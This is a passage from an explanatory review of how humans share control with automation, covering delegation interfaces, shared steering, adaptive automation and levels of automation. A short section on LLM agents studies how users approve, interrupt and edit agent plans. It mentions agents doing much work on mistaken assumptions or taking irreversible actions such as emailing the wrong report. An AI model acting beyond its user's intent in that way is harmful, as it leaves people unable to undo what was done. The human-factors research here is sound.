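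Miller separates the level of detail from the level of authority, which is how much the software may do without checking with the supervisor. At one extreme, it may carry out a task without reporting on it. At lower levels, it must report afterwards, let the supervisor override it, or wait for approval. It may also be limited to recommending a plan or commenting on the supervisor's own. The supervisor could set the level separately for each stage, for instance by requiring approval for the takeoff but not for the flight to the target. This would let an operator keep approval for the one step that worries them without having to approve the others.

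This was still a proposal in 2005. Miller acknowledged that existing versions of Playbook had largely held authority constant. These versions developed whatever plan they could within the operator's instructions, then submitted it for approval before or while carrying it out. Miller also warned that a right to override does not guarantee that the supervisor will step in on time or that the system will stay stable afterwards.

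### Capturing the flag with robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a computer simulation of capture the flag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants could direct a robot from point to point, which the researchers treated as manual control, or assign it an automated play, such as patrolling the border.

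In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. The delegation interface increased the share of missions that succeeded and shortened the time they took. In the second, participants did better with both plays and manual control than with either alone, although they reported a slightly higher workload. That result is the most direct experimental support so far for the case against all-or-nothing control.

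Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the eight interfaces that the third experiment compared. They differed in the commands they offered and in how many robots a command could apply to. Participants could give waypoints, plays, and "super-plays", which coordinate several robots in attack, defence or a mixture of both.

| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any group the participant selects |
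|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Super-plays only | Not possible | Restricted | Flexible |
| All three | Not tested | Not tested | Most flexible |

With four robots a side, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight a side. They reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and when they had only waypoints than when they had automated plays.

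Furukawa, who took part in the research, suggests that flexibility itself became a burden. With four robots, the most flexible interface allows 15 different groups, counting single robots. A participant can give any group waypoints or a play, and can give a super-play to the 11 groups with more than one robot, which makes 41 combinations of group and command type. With eight robots, there are 255 groups and 757 combinations. These totals don't include the choice of which play to use or where to put a waypoint. Participants don't consider every combination one by one, but they do have to settle on a group and a command while the opponents are moving.

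To test this explanation, Furukawa simulated the participants' mental work. The model broke the job into small steps of noticing, deciding and acting, and estimated how much each step demanded of the operator's eyes, hands and attention. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each interface and team size, simulating 60 seconds of play each time. The simulated workload resembled what participants had reported, and it was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots.

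The simulation supports the explanation less strongly than this match suggests. Furukawa assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options, and that operators are generally twice as likely to need to intervene manually with eight robots as with four. These assumptions are reasonable, but they already contain much of the conclusion. The first version also underestimated workload for the interfaces that command all the robots at once. Furukawa then changed the assumed chance of manual intervention for those interfaces, and the match improved.

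The experiments have limits too. They used capture the flag, a game with a small set of plays, and one of the researchers, Miller, helped invent Playbook. With eight robots, flexible interfaces lost their advantage over restricted ones, which does not mean they did worse.

The game is especially relevant to partial correction. In Furukawa's example, an operator assigns a super-play to the whole team, sees that it no longer suits the situation and reassigns only some of the robots while the others carry on.

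### Planning who can help with what

Playbook starts from a supervisor who delegates work to subordinates. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, several of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), focus instead on the help that people and robots need from each other. They set out a method for designers to follow before they build anything.

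The designers first divide the job into subtasks. For each one, they ask whether the robot can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it at all, and they ask the same about the person. Then they ask whether the other party could help, and whether that help would be essential or would make the work faster or more reliable. Finally, they work out what the two must be able to see, predict and change for the help to be possible. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. *Predictability* means that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.

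The following invented example applies the method to a robot that has to turn a valve in a damaged building while its operator watches from a distance.

| Subtask | Robot alone | How the operator can help | What the operator must see | What the operator must predict | What the operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Unreliable in poor light | Correct its position | The robot's estimate, drawn over the camera image | Where the robot will reach | The estimated position |
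| Grip the valve | Usually works | Adjust the grip | The position of the hand | A preview of the grip | The angle of the hand |
| Turn the valve | Can turn it, but can't tell if it is stuck | Judge whether to continue | The force on the hand | How far the next turn will go | The size of the turn, or whether to let go |

Suppose the robot estimates that the valve is five centimetres to the left of its true position. If the operator could only start or stop the automation, they would have to steer the whole arm by remote control. With the controls in the first row of the table, the operator drags the estimate five centimetres to the right, and the robot plans and makes the movement itself. Designers can also use the table to decide which controls are worth building. An operator probably doesn't need to adjust each motor in the arm, because the robot moves its arm well once it has the valve's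 correct position.

Playbook lets an operator choose how much detail to give within a hierarchy that somebody else has built, while coactive design helps the builders find the points where a person could probably help. Coactive design depends on the builders guessing correctly where the machine will be weak, so a failure that nobody listed may still leave the operator without a suitable control.

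### What the robotics contests showed

The IHMC team used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a series of contests in which the US defence research agency asked teams to operate robots in simulated disasters. The first stage, in June 2013, took place entirely in software. Twenty-six teams from eight countries each had to get a simulated humanoid robot to drive a vehicle, cross rough ground and connect a hose. IHMC came first with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the second-place team scored 39.

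Teams then moved to physical robots. At the trials in December 2013, IHMC came second with 20 of 32 points, behind the Japanese team SCHAFT with 27. IHMC came second again at the finals in June 2015. Its robot fell on the first day but completed all eight tasks on the second day, in a little over 50 minutes. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, completed them in about 44 minutes.

These results show that a team could use coactive design to build a system that worked under time pressure, with limited communication between the operators and the robot. It would be hard to learn this from a laboratory study of one small task. The results can't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their walking software, programmers, operators and amount of practice, and no team entered both with and without coactive design.

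The virtual contest gives the fairest comparison because every team had the same simulated robot. In the finals, several other teams also used IHMC's robot model, Atlas, and IHMC outscored them all. But a robot that balances better also scores higher, regardless of what its operators can see and change. And because the ranking can depend on one fall, it is weak evidence of small differences between teams.

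### Editing the plans of software agents

Users of software agents now face a similar choice. These agents are programs built on language models that can browse websites, edit files and run commands with little supervision. An agent that asks permission for every action can interrupt its user dozens of times in one task. If the user turns off these requests, the agent may do a lot of work on a mistaken assumption before anyone notices.

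Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, offers choices between full automation and full manual control. It shows its plan as a list of steps that the user can edit before work starts. The user can interrupt at any time to correct it or take over the web browser, and then hand the task back. The program also asks for approval before certain actions, such as those that are hard to undo.

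In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) tested the prototype on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools. It answered 30.3 percent correctly alone and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user that had additional information about the tasks. The simulated user was another language model, so the result shows how much well-informed help can add, but not whether a busy person would notice the same problems or bother to correct them.

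In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues studied a document editor in which scientists plan research with an agent. A user can assign each step of a plan to the agent or to themselves, edit the step or its result, and run it again. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, participants found this agent easier to steer than one they directed through a chat window, and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week. Both groups were small, and participants' greater sense of control does not show that they got better results.

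Use of a commercial agent suggests that many people don't want to approve each step for long. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with about 5 percent for new users.

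These two findings are consistent, because a user who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting the agent, whereas a user who lets it run has to stop it when something looks wrong. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to intervening only when they see a problem. The figures don't show whether these users intervened at the right moments. They also compare users with different amounts of experience, who may differ in other ways.

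A user who can edit a plan halfway through a task can change the remaining steps but may be unable to reverse the completed ones. For example, if an agent has already emailed the wrong version of a report to a client, correcting the plan won't unsend the email.

### Choosing the level of detail is work too

Operators who can choose how much detail to give have an extra decision to make. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, notes that calling a play is very fast, that more detailed instructions take more time and effort, and that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still. In return, the supervisor better understands what the subordinate will do, and perhaps gets a better result.

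Whether the extra detail is worthwhile depends on how often the standard play goes wrong. Suppose calling a play takes 5 seconds, giving detailed instructions takes 40, and repairing an unsuitable plan takes 60. If the detailed instructions always work, the play saves time on average as long as fewer than about 58 percent of its plans need repair. This counts only the operator's time. An operator who expects to notice a mistake too late, or who can't undo it, has good reason to give detailed instructions even if the play rarely fails.

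Unusual situations are a more serious problem, because designers write plays for situations they can foresee. The less a situation resembles those, the more detail operators have to supply, often when they are already busy, so Playbook can become clumsy automation too. Designers can reduce this problem by giving operators a few fast, general corrections, such as "stay away from this area", but they can't remove it by adding more levels of detail.

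### When the shared model is wrong

Delegation also relies on unstated assumptions about rules and priorities, which Miller calls a "backplane". His example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The captain doesn't need to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everybody knows the rules of the game and of society. A machine has only the assumptions its designers built in.

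Some industrial systems already have part of such a background. Refineries and nuclear plants have built-in protections that limit what a controller's command can do, and some unmanned aircraft return to a set point if they lose contact with their operator. Miller wants designers to connect such rules to the instructions. For instance, if a play would leave an aircraft with only its minimum fuel, the software should warn the supervising pilot before the play begins.

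Some gaps in the task model are obvious. Miller gives the example of ordering an airborne aircraft to carry out a mission whose first subtask is to take off. The software has to recognise that this step is complete or no longer necessary. Other gaps are harder to see. An operator may believe that "Fly to target" includes keeping away from towns, while the software only finds the shortest safe route. Whenever that route happens to avoid towns, the aircraft flies as the operator expects, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, as a pilot's misunderstanding of a mode can.

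The way designers divide a task also limits which corrections are easy. An operator can move one waypoint by opening the stage that contains it, but cutting the whole mission's fuel use by 10 percent may require changing the aircraft, the altitude, the route and the order of the targets, because no single branch of the hierarchy controls fuel. If the system accepts policies, the operator could request that cut in one instruction.

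Miller concludes that delegation is "not a panacea", because in any moderately complex system explicit instructions and unstated assumptions can combine to produce unexpected behaviour. Even an operator who has delegated in the right amount of detail can be surprised, and needs feedback that shows how the software has interpreted the instructions, preferably before it acts on them.

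## Can control be shared or handed over gradually?

Even the quickest instruction takes a second or two, which may be too long when a car is drifting off the road. For continuous tasks such as steering, engineers have tried having a person and a machine work the same control at once. Others have proposed systems that hand over one task, or even one decision, when needed.

### Two sets of forces on one wheel

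In *haptic shared control*, a motor turns the steering wheel or stick while a person holds it ("haptic" means relating to touch). *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines it as control in which the person and the automation can both exert forces on the wheel or stick, and its position still directly steers the vehicle. A driver can relax and let the motor turn the wheel or, if the driver disagrees with the motor's steering, push harder without pressing a button.

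In its simplest form, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated:

*total torque* = *driver's torque* + *K* × (*machine's preferred angle* − *actual angle*)

Torque is turning force, and *K* is the stiffness of the spring. If *K* is zero, the driver steers manually. Suppose the driver wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees away from the machine's target angle. If *K* is 0.05 newton metres per degree, the driver has to resist 0.5 newton metres, which is like holding up a 270-gram weight hung from the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across. If *K* is 1, the driver has to resist 10 newton metres, and the weight would be about 5.4 kilograms. If *K* is much larger, nobody can hold the wheel away from the target angle, and the steering is effectively automatic. The formula leaves out the forces from the tyres.

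Designers can choose any stiffness in between, and a computer can change it while the vehicle is moving. The wheel is also both display and control, because the driver feels which way the machine is steering and corrects it with the same hands. But a driver who feels a pull to the left can't tell from the force alone whether the machine has detected a hazard on the right or misread the lane markings.

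Some designs lose part of this advantage. In 2007 de Stigter and colleagues proposed a system that flew the aircraft by itself while the pilot kept the stick centred, and added any stick movement to its own commands. The pilot felt the automation's actions as forces to resist. Abbink and colleagues argue that this design makes it hard for the pilot to know when and how to disagree with the automation, because the stick's position no longer shows which commands the aircraft is receiving.

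### What drivers gained and lost

Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* reported three simulator experiments in 2005 with the same 11 drivers. Each drive lasted nearly five minutes at 15 miles per hour. Drivers followed a yellow line along the middle of the road and steered around 30 obstacles on it. A motor pulled the steering wheel towards the line, but the automation could not detect the obstacles. The motor acted like a weak spring, with a stiffness of about 0.02 newton metres per degree, and never pulled with more than 0.82 newton metres, so drivers could easily overpower it.

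In the second experiment, the screen stayed blank unless the driver pressed a key for a one-second view. In the third, drivers also had to say which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

| Experiment | Error in following the line, with the motor's help | Obstacles hit without help | Obstacles hit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 30% lower | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| Screen mostly blank | 41% lower | 1.8% | 6.4% |
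| Steering and locating tones | 38% lower | 3.4% | 4.3% (difference not significant) |

With the motor's help, drivers also asked to see the road 29 percent less often, which is a substantial benefit. They responded to the tones 18 milliseconds faster, but that is too small a gain to matter much on a real road.

The extra collisions happened because the motor was always pulling the car towards the obstacles. Without resistance from the drivers, the car would have hit every one, so they corrected the automation nearly every time, but they still did worse than when they steered alone. Because the pull was so weak, they may have started to turn too late or turned slightly too little, and the experiments can't show which.

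### Sharing the wheel or taking it over

Most studies of haptic shared control have compared it with manual driving, as Abbink and colleagues pointed out in 2011. That comparison can't show whether sharing control works better than a takeover. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues compared the two directly in *Who's the Boss?* (2020). Eleven drivers steered a simulated vehicle along a road with ten obstacles per run. The driver couldn't see two of the obstacles, and the automation couldn't detect another two.

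The drivers used three arrangements. With the shared wheel, the driver and the motor steered together. With the takeover button, the automation steered until the driver pressed the button to switch it off. With automatic takeover, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision, and then the motor took full control of the wheel.

| Obstacles hit | Both could detect the obstacle | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | Total |
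|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wheel | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Takeover button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Automatic takeover | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |

Drivers had the fewest collisions with the shared wheel, but the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. They began to swerve about 0.9 metres earlier with the shared wheel than with the button, which is less than a tenth of a second at the vehicle's speed of 10 metres per second.

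The drivers and the automation each avoided every obstacle they could detect when steering alone, but together they hit nine that both could detect. Sharing control can therefore cause failures that neither would have alone.

The researchers had told the drivers that the automation would miss two obstacles in each run, so the drivers had good reason to keep watching and be ready to press the button. After months of trouble-free driving, the same people might be much slower to press it, and perhaps slower to resist the shared wheel too.

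*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using silent failures. Twenty-four people in a simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 kilometres per hour. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. In one arrangement, the driver and the motor shared control of the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the motor gave up all control as soon as the driver applied a small force, and took it back gradually after the driver stopped applying force.

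Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner with the shared wheel, and their strongest push on the wheel was about 0.6 standard deviations lower. They also kept a somewhat larger margin before a collision. The difference in reaction time may partly come from the measurement, because the researchers timed the reaction to the start of opposing forces in one arrangement and to the change of authority in the other. The larger safety margin does not have this problem, but the evidence for it was weaker.

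### When the driver and the machine disagree

George and colleagues expected the shared wheel to produce less conflict between the driver's forces and the motor's, but found no difference. Drivers who experienced more conflict were less likely to say the car had understood their intentions. The researchers consider all these results preliminary, partly because the participants came from one university community.

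Abbink and colleagues had run into the same problem at Delft University of Technology. Their lane-keeping system stiffened the steering wheel as the car approached the edge of its lane. Drivers stayed in the lane better and steered less, but sometimes they steered against the motor because they wanted to take a different path.

A lane change makes this conflict unavoidable, since a motor that keeps the car in its lane resists a driver who wants to leave it. Designers could switch the motor off whenever the driver indicates, but drivers sometimes forget to. The Delft group instead let the computer switch its target to the new lane when the driver pushed hard enough and the surroundings allowed it. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, which was less steep if they indicated. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), an article on touch signals in automated cars, drivers had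 to push harder at the start of a lane change than in manual driving, but they kept to their lane better and felt comfortable and in control.

This solution adds a mode change of its own. The driver causes it by pushing, but the computer decides how hard is hard enough.

Obstacles pose a worse problem, because a compromise between two safe paths can lead to a collision. Suppose that, to pass an obstacle, the driver pushes the wheel toward 10 degrees left and the machine pushes it toward 10 degrees right. If the driver's arms are as stiff as the motor's spring, the wheel settles at center and the car drives straight into the obstacle. If the driver's arms are three times as stiff, the wheel settles only 5 degrees to the left, which may not be enough.

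In 2010, Della Penna and colleagues at Delft published a design that addresses this by weakening the spring around the angle that leads to the obstacle. In very urgent cases, the motor also pushes the wheel away from that angle. The driver chooses a side, and the motor helps with the turn. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this system than without any help, and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. *Buzz Buzz* gives figures from another Delft experiment, by Mulder and Abbink in 2011. When the obstacle was 1.4 seconds away, drivers hit it 15.2 percent of the time with a shared wheel and 21.2 percent without one.

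### When the support stops

A driver who shares the steering with a motor still has to cope if the motor stops. Suppose the tyres tend to straighten the wheel in a long bend, and holding it in place takes 2 newton metres of torque. The motor supplies 1.5 and the driver 0.5. If the motor cuts out, the wheel starts to straighten until the driver supplies the other 1.5. This is a small bumpy transfer of control. The driver is better placed than one whose hands are off the wheel, but has had less practice at supplying the full torque than one who steers unaided. Designers could soften the change by reducing the motor's torque over several seconds, provided the fault leaves the motor working.

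Long use may also change how people drive. Abbink and colleagues expected drivers who feel the automation's actions to keep their skills and notice errors more easily. They acknowledged that this was unproven and that researchers had paid little attention to over-reliance, dependence on the system or loss of skill. The three groups of experiments by Griffiths and Gillespie, Bhardwaj and George don't settle the question, because the support stayed available throughout each assisted drive. A driver who learned to steer lightly with the motor's help might steer too lightly on the first bend without it.

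Some researchers use shared steering to teach. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a training system with an adjustable level of assistance. At level 100, the motor cancels the learner's force on the wheel, so the learner can feel the automation's steering but can't change it.

### Tight and loose rein

A rider can let a horse pick its way along a path and still feel through the reins what it is doing, or shorten the reins and direct it closely. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed this relationship as a model for vehicle automation in a 2003 NASA report. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator version by Goodrich and colleagues, published in 2008, with two settings:

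- In *loose rein*, the automation has most of the authority. The stick is stiff around the automation's preferred position, and the pilot mainly feels what it is doing.
- In *tight rein*, the stick is less stiff and the pilot does most of the steering.

The names describe the rider's grip, so the stick is stiffer (has a higher *K*) in loose rein than in tight rein.

A pilot who keeps pushing firmly in loose rein switches the system to tight rein. This is a natural way to correct the automation, because the pilot is already pushing against it. The automation may then offer to return to loose rein, or it may switch back by itself, which is an indirect mode change. The pilot should at least feel the stick stiffen, which is harder to miss than a new label on a display.

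The idea gives pilots useful settings between manual and automatic flight, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Abbink and colleagues report no test results for the flight simulator version, and in 2011 they found little published evaluation of the versions for cars. In *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues list a third setting, "secured" rein, but warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart and that designers should not offer every setting that is technically possible.

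### Changing the division of work automatically

Haptic shared control suits tasks that people do continuously with their hands, but much of a pilot's work, such as planning a route or managing fuel, has no physical control to share. *Adaptive automation* instead moves whole tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. In the usual version, the pilot does a task until the workload becomes too high, and then the computer does it until the workload falls.

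*Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) reviews several possible triggers. A system could monitor the pilot's errors, but it would then react only after the pilot had begun to struggle. It could also use a model of the pilot's behaviour or respond to events such as an emergency. Prinzel and others had built laboratory systems that estimated from brain waves how engaged a person was in a tracking task, and used the estimate to regulate that engagement.

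Supporters hope that adaptive automation will keep pilots alert and in practice by having them do each task by hand some of the time. They also have a good argument for letting the computer start the handover, since an overloaded pilot may be too busy to ask for help or may not notice the need for it.

Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that such automation was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to do their job. Every time the system reallocates a task on its own, it makes an indirect mode change. It does this when the pilot is busiest, in response to a measurement the pilot may not be able to see.

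Automatic handovers can be hard to follow. Suppose a computer rates a pilot's workload from 0 to 100, and managing the fuel adds 20 points. The computer takes over the fuel when the rating exceeds 70. At 75, it takes the task and the rating drops to 55. If it returned the task whenever the rating fell below 70, the pilot would get it straight back, the rating would return to 75, and the task would keep moving back and forth.

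Designers can stop this by returning the task only when the rating falls below 50. But then, at a rating of 60, either the pilot or the computer may be managing the fuel, depending on what happened earlier. A pilot who has lost track is in the same position as Degani with his cruise control. Clearly displaying who has each task would help. So would asking the pilot to approve each change, though that gives the pilot one more thing to do at a busy moment.

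The automatic takeover that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested shows what can go wrong when an event triggers a change of control. It was meant to save drivers from obstacles they had failed to notice. Yet when the obstacle was invisible to the driver, the vehicle hit 19 of 66, compared with three for the shared wheel and four for the takeover button. To the driver, the road looked clear and the wheel suddenly began to turn. When the vehicle avoided the obstacle, it began to swerve about 3 metres later than with the shared wheel. Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret late swerves like these as a sign that drivers were not prepared to give up control.

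That experiment tested one abrupt design and did not measure workload. The US Army experiment described earlier tested a system that adapted to workload, but the results concern the system's display and don't show whether the adaptation was useful.

### Asking for help with one decision

When automation reaches its limit, it usually hands the whole task back to a person. In *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)*, Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg (2022) propose that the automation should instead request the one decision it needs and keep doing the rest.

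Their example is an imagined air traffic control system in which automation keeps aircraft apart while a controller sets goals and coordinates with other controllers. Two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the minimum of five nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would take it too near a neighbouring controller's airspace. That controller might well allow it, but the automation has no authority to ask, so it consults its own controller, who can. If the answer is no, or there is no answer, the automation turns the aircraft left, which is safe but takes longer.

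The process has four phases. The automation detects that it needs help, determines whether, when and how to ask, receives the controller's response, and carries out the solution. Nylin and colleagues focus mostly on the second phase.

How the automation should ask for approval depends on the controller's role. It could ask to turn the aircraft right by a certain number of degrees, but the controller would then have to study the traffic to find out why. It would be better to match the request to the decision the controller has to make, by telling them that the aircraft needs to fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring airspace than the rules allow and that there is no conflicting traffic there.

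When the automation asks depends on how busy the controller is. Suppose the aircraft has to begin its turn by 10:06 and the controller needs two minutes to decide, so the automation must ask by 10:04. If the controller is handling another problem until 10:02, the automation can wait until then. If the controller will be busy until 10:05, the automation chooses the left turn without asking.

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, an undated manuscript by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, presents essentially the same proposal under another name, with the same two aircraft. Both versions are concepts. The researchers played the traffic scenario in a simulator, but they scripted the aircraft's movements because the automation did not exist, and they ran no experiment with controllers. The automation would also have to measure the controller's workload, perhaps by tracking eye movements, which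 is a practical difficulty for adaptive automation too.

Nylin and colleagues intend the Reduced Autonomy Workspace only for non-critical situations, where a missed answer would reduce efficiency but not safety. Alarms and backup procedures would still have to handle emergencies. The proposal also depends on the automation detecting when it has reached its limits. The simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist would not have requested help, because it had not detected the motorcyclist. Nylin and colleagues hope controllers will no longer need to monitor the automation if they can trust it to request help. But a controller who stopped monitoring would be less likely to catch an error the automation had missed.

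## Is it sometimes safer to have full automation or none?

Delegation, shared steering and requests for help are all ways of dividing a task between a person and a machine. Some human factors researchers think designers should avoid dividing it. They think a machine that does most of a job can be more dangerous than either a machine that does all of it or no machine at all.

### Norman's case against the middle

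Norman argued in 1989 that automation had reached an intermediate level of intelligence. An autopilot could do much of a pilot's work, but it could not handle every abnormality or discuss its difficulties with the crew. He concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent. He thought the machines weren't powerful enough, although many people at the time were complaining of "overautomation".

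In a 2005 column for the magazine Interactions, *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, he summarised his earlier argument more sharply as "Either have no automation or full automation". He had not gone that far in the 1989 paper, where he also accepted automation that does part of a job, provided it keeps the operators informed.

The column applied the argument to cars. At a car company's research laboratory in Japan, Norman had found that adaptive cruise control, lane control and automatic toll payment all existed or nearly did. Together, they could keep a car going along a highway for hours while its driver slept, a combination the research team had never considered.

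In his keynote talk *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), Norman explained why he expected automation to be worse in cars than in aircraft. Pilots train regularly in simulators and often have minutes to deal with a problem. An ordinary driver has a second or two, and at 60 miles per hour the car covers about 30 metres each second. The more reliable the automation, the less the driver has to do and the more their attention wanders.

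Norman welcomed fully automated cars, but he did not recommend manual driving in the meantime. He wanted the driver to keep deciding where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car controlled the details of steering, braking and accelerating. By 2014 he was recommending this kind of partial automation while warning against another.

### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that designers should hold automation back until it can take over the whole task with perfect reliability, and then automate all of it at once. They write that anything in between "only causes problems for system performance". Under this approach, human involvement would stay high as the technology improves and then drop straight to zero.

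Young and Stanton's detailed position is less sweeping than that sentence, because they accept automation of subtasks that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability. Their examples include stability control in cars and the computers that pilots need to fly some fast jets. They object to machines that take over part of a task people control consciously, especially machines that rely on a person as the fallback.

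For a task as complex as driving, they expected to wait several decades. Until then, they would use the same sensors to inform the driver. Adaptive cruise control, for example, measures the gap to the car in front and how fast it is closing. Drivers find closing speed hard to judge, so the car could display it or give a warning and let them control their own speed. More visible brake lights might provide some of the same help.

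The weakest part of the rule is its demand for perfect reliability, which human drivers don't meet either. Young and Stanton acknowledge an estimate that cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such estimates may leave out the harm automation does to human performance. That is a good reply for cars that need a supervisor, but it doesn't apply to driverless cars, which don't rely on a person's attention.

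### How a more reliable machine can cause more accidents

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a supervisor watches a machine and prevents an accident whenever they notice one of its dangerous errors:

*accidents per hour* = *dangerous errors per hour* × *share of errors the supervisor misses*

| The machine makes a dangerous error once every | Share missed | One accident every |
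|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1% | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 5% | 20,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 5,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 100% | 10,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 100% | 100,000 hours |

Making the machine ten times more reliable reduces accidents if the supervisor's lapses grow fivefold, but increases them if the lapses grow twentyfold. If a person working alone had an accident every 8,000 hours, only the machine in the third row would be worse than no automation.

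The share missed can't rise above 100 percent, so the danger eventually passes. The machine in the last row is far from perfect, but it is much safer with nobody watching than any of the others. The research on vigilance that Norman and Young and Stanton rely on gives good reason to expect more lapses as machines improve, but a car manufacturer can't learn from it whether the increase will be fivefold or twentyfold.

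### Ten levels of automation

To test whether partial automation is less safe than full automation or none, researchers need a way to measure how automated a system is. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its later, widely quoted form has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
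| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto it, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is a form of management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports. A machine that reports less therefore ranks as more automated on this scale, although a designer could build one that acts entirely on its own and reports everything it does.

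In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. One hospital might let a computer diagnose a patient on its own and let the physician alone choose the treatment, while another might do the reverse. Both systems are partly automated, but the physician's work is very different in each.

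### What happened when the automation failed

In an experiment Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, participants took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. Those who kept some control over the decisions lost less of that awareness. On this evidence, an intermediate level of automation looked better than full automation for anyone who might have to take over.

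A later experiment, reported in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicated this. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked, they performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

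Even without a failure, performance was significantly worse under one intermediate arrangement, in which the person and the computer generated options together, than when either generated them alone. When the computer chose among the options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. These results make it hard to call intermediate automation good or bad in general.

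*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the broadest test so far, the same group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. The group ranked the systems in each study by degree of automation (DOA) and calculated how closely performance followed the ranking. A score of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

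The average score was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to decline, scoring −0.29. The group calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

The trade-off was largest in six studies where the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. Their scores were +0.68 and −0.90, but the second is uncertain because at most three of the six studies measured performance after a failure. Still, the result fits Young and Stanton's advice to inform drivers rather than decide for them.

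The meta-analysis gives less support to the idea of a cliff edge. The studies found a gradual trade-off, with each step towards automation tending to improve routine work and worsen recovery from failure. An "all or nothing" rule would require partial automation to be worse than both full automation and none. If a person has to recover from the failures, the most automated system is the riskiest choice.

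### Do the results apply to real control rooms?

David Kaber, who helped run the 1999 experiment, reopened the debate with a 2018 article on models that divide automation into levels. He acknowledged that experiments on the levels had given inconsistent results. But he thought designers still found them useful and shouldn't discard them without a replacement, and he called for more detailed versions. EE World reports that Kaber's version of Level 3 driving would involve the driver more than the car industry's definition does, particularly in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system.

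Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), replied that more detail would not fix the idea. They noted that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included participants other than students. Among those four, more automation was associated with better routine performance in one study, worse performance in another and no difference in the other two.

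They also cited an aviation working group's report that several airlines had tried policies based on fixed levels of automation and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computer on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale from less to more automation.

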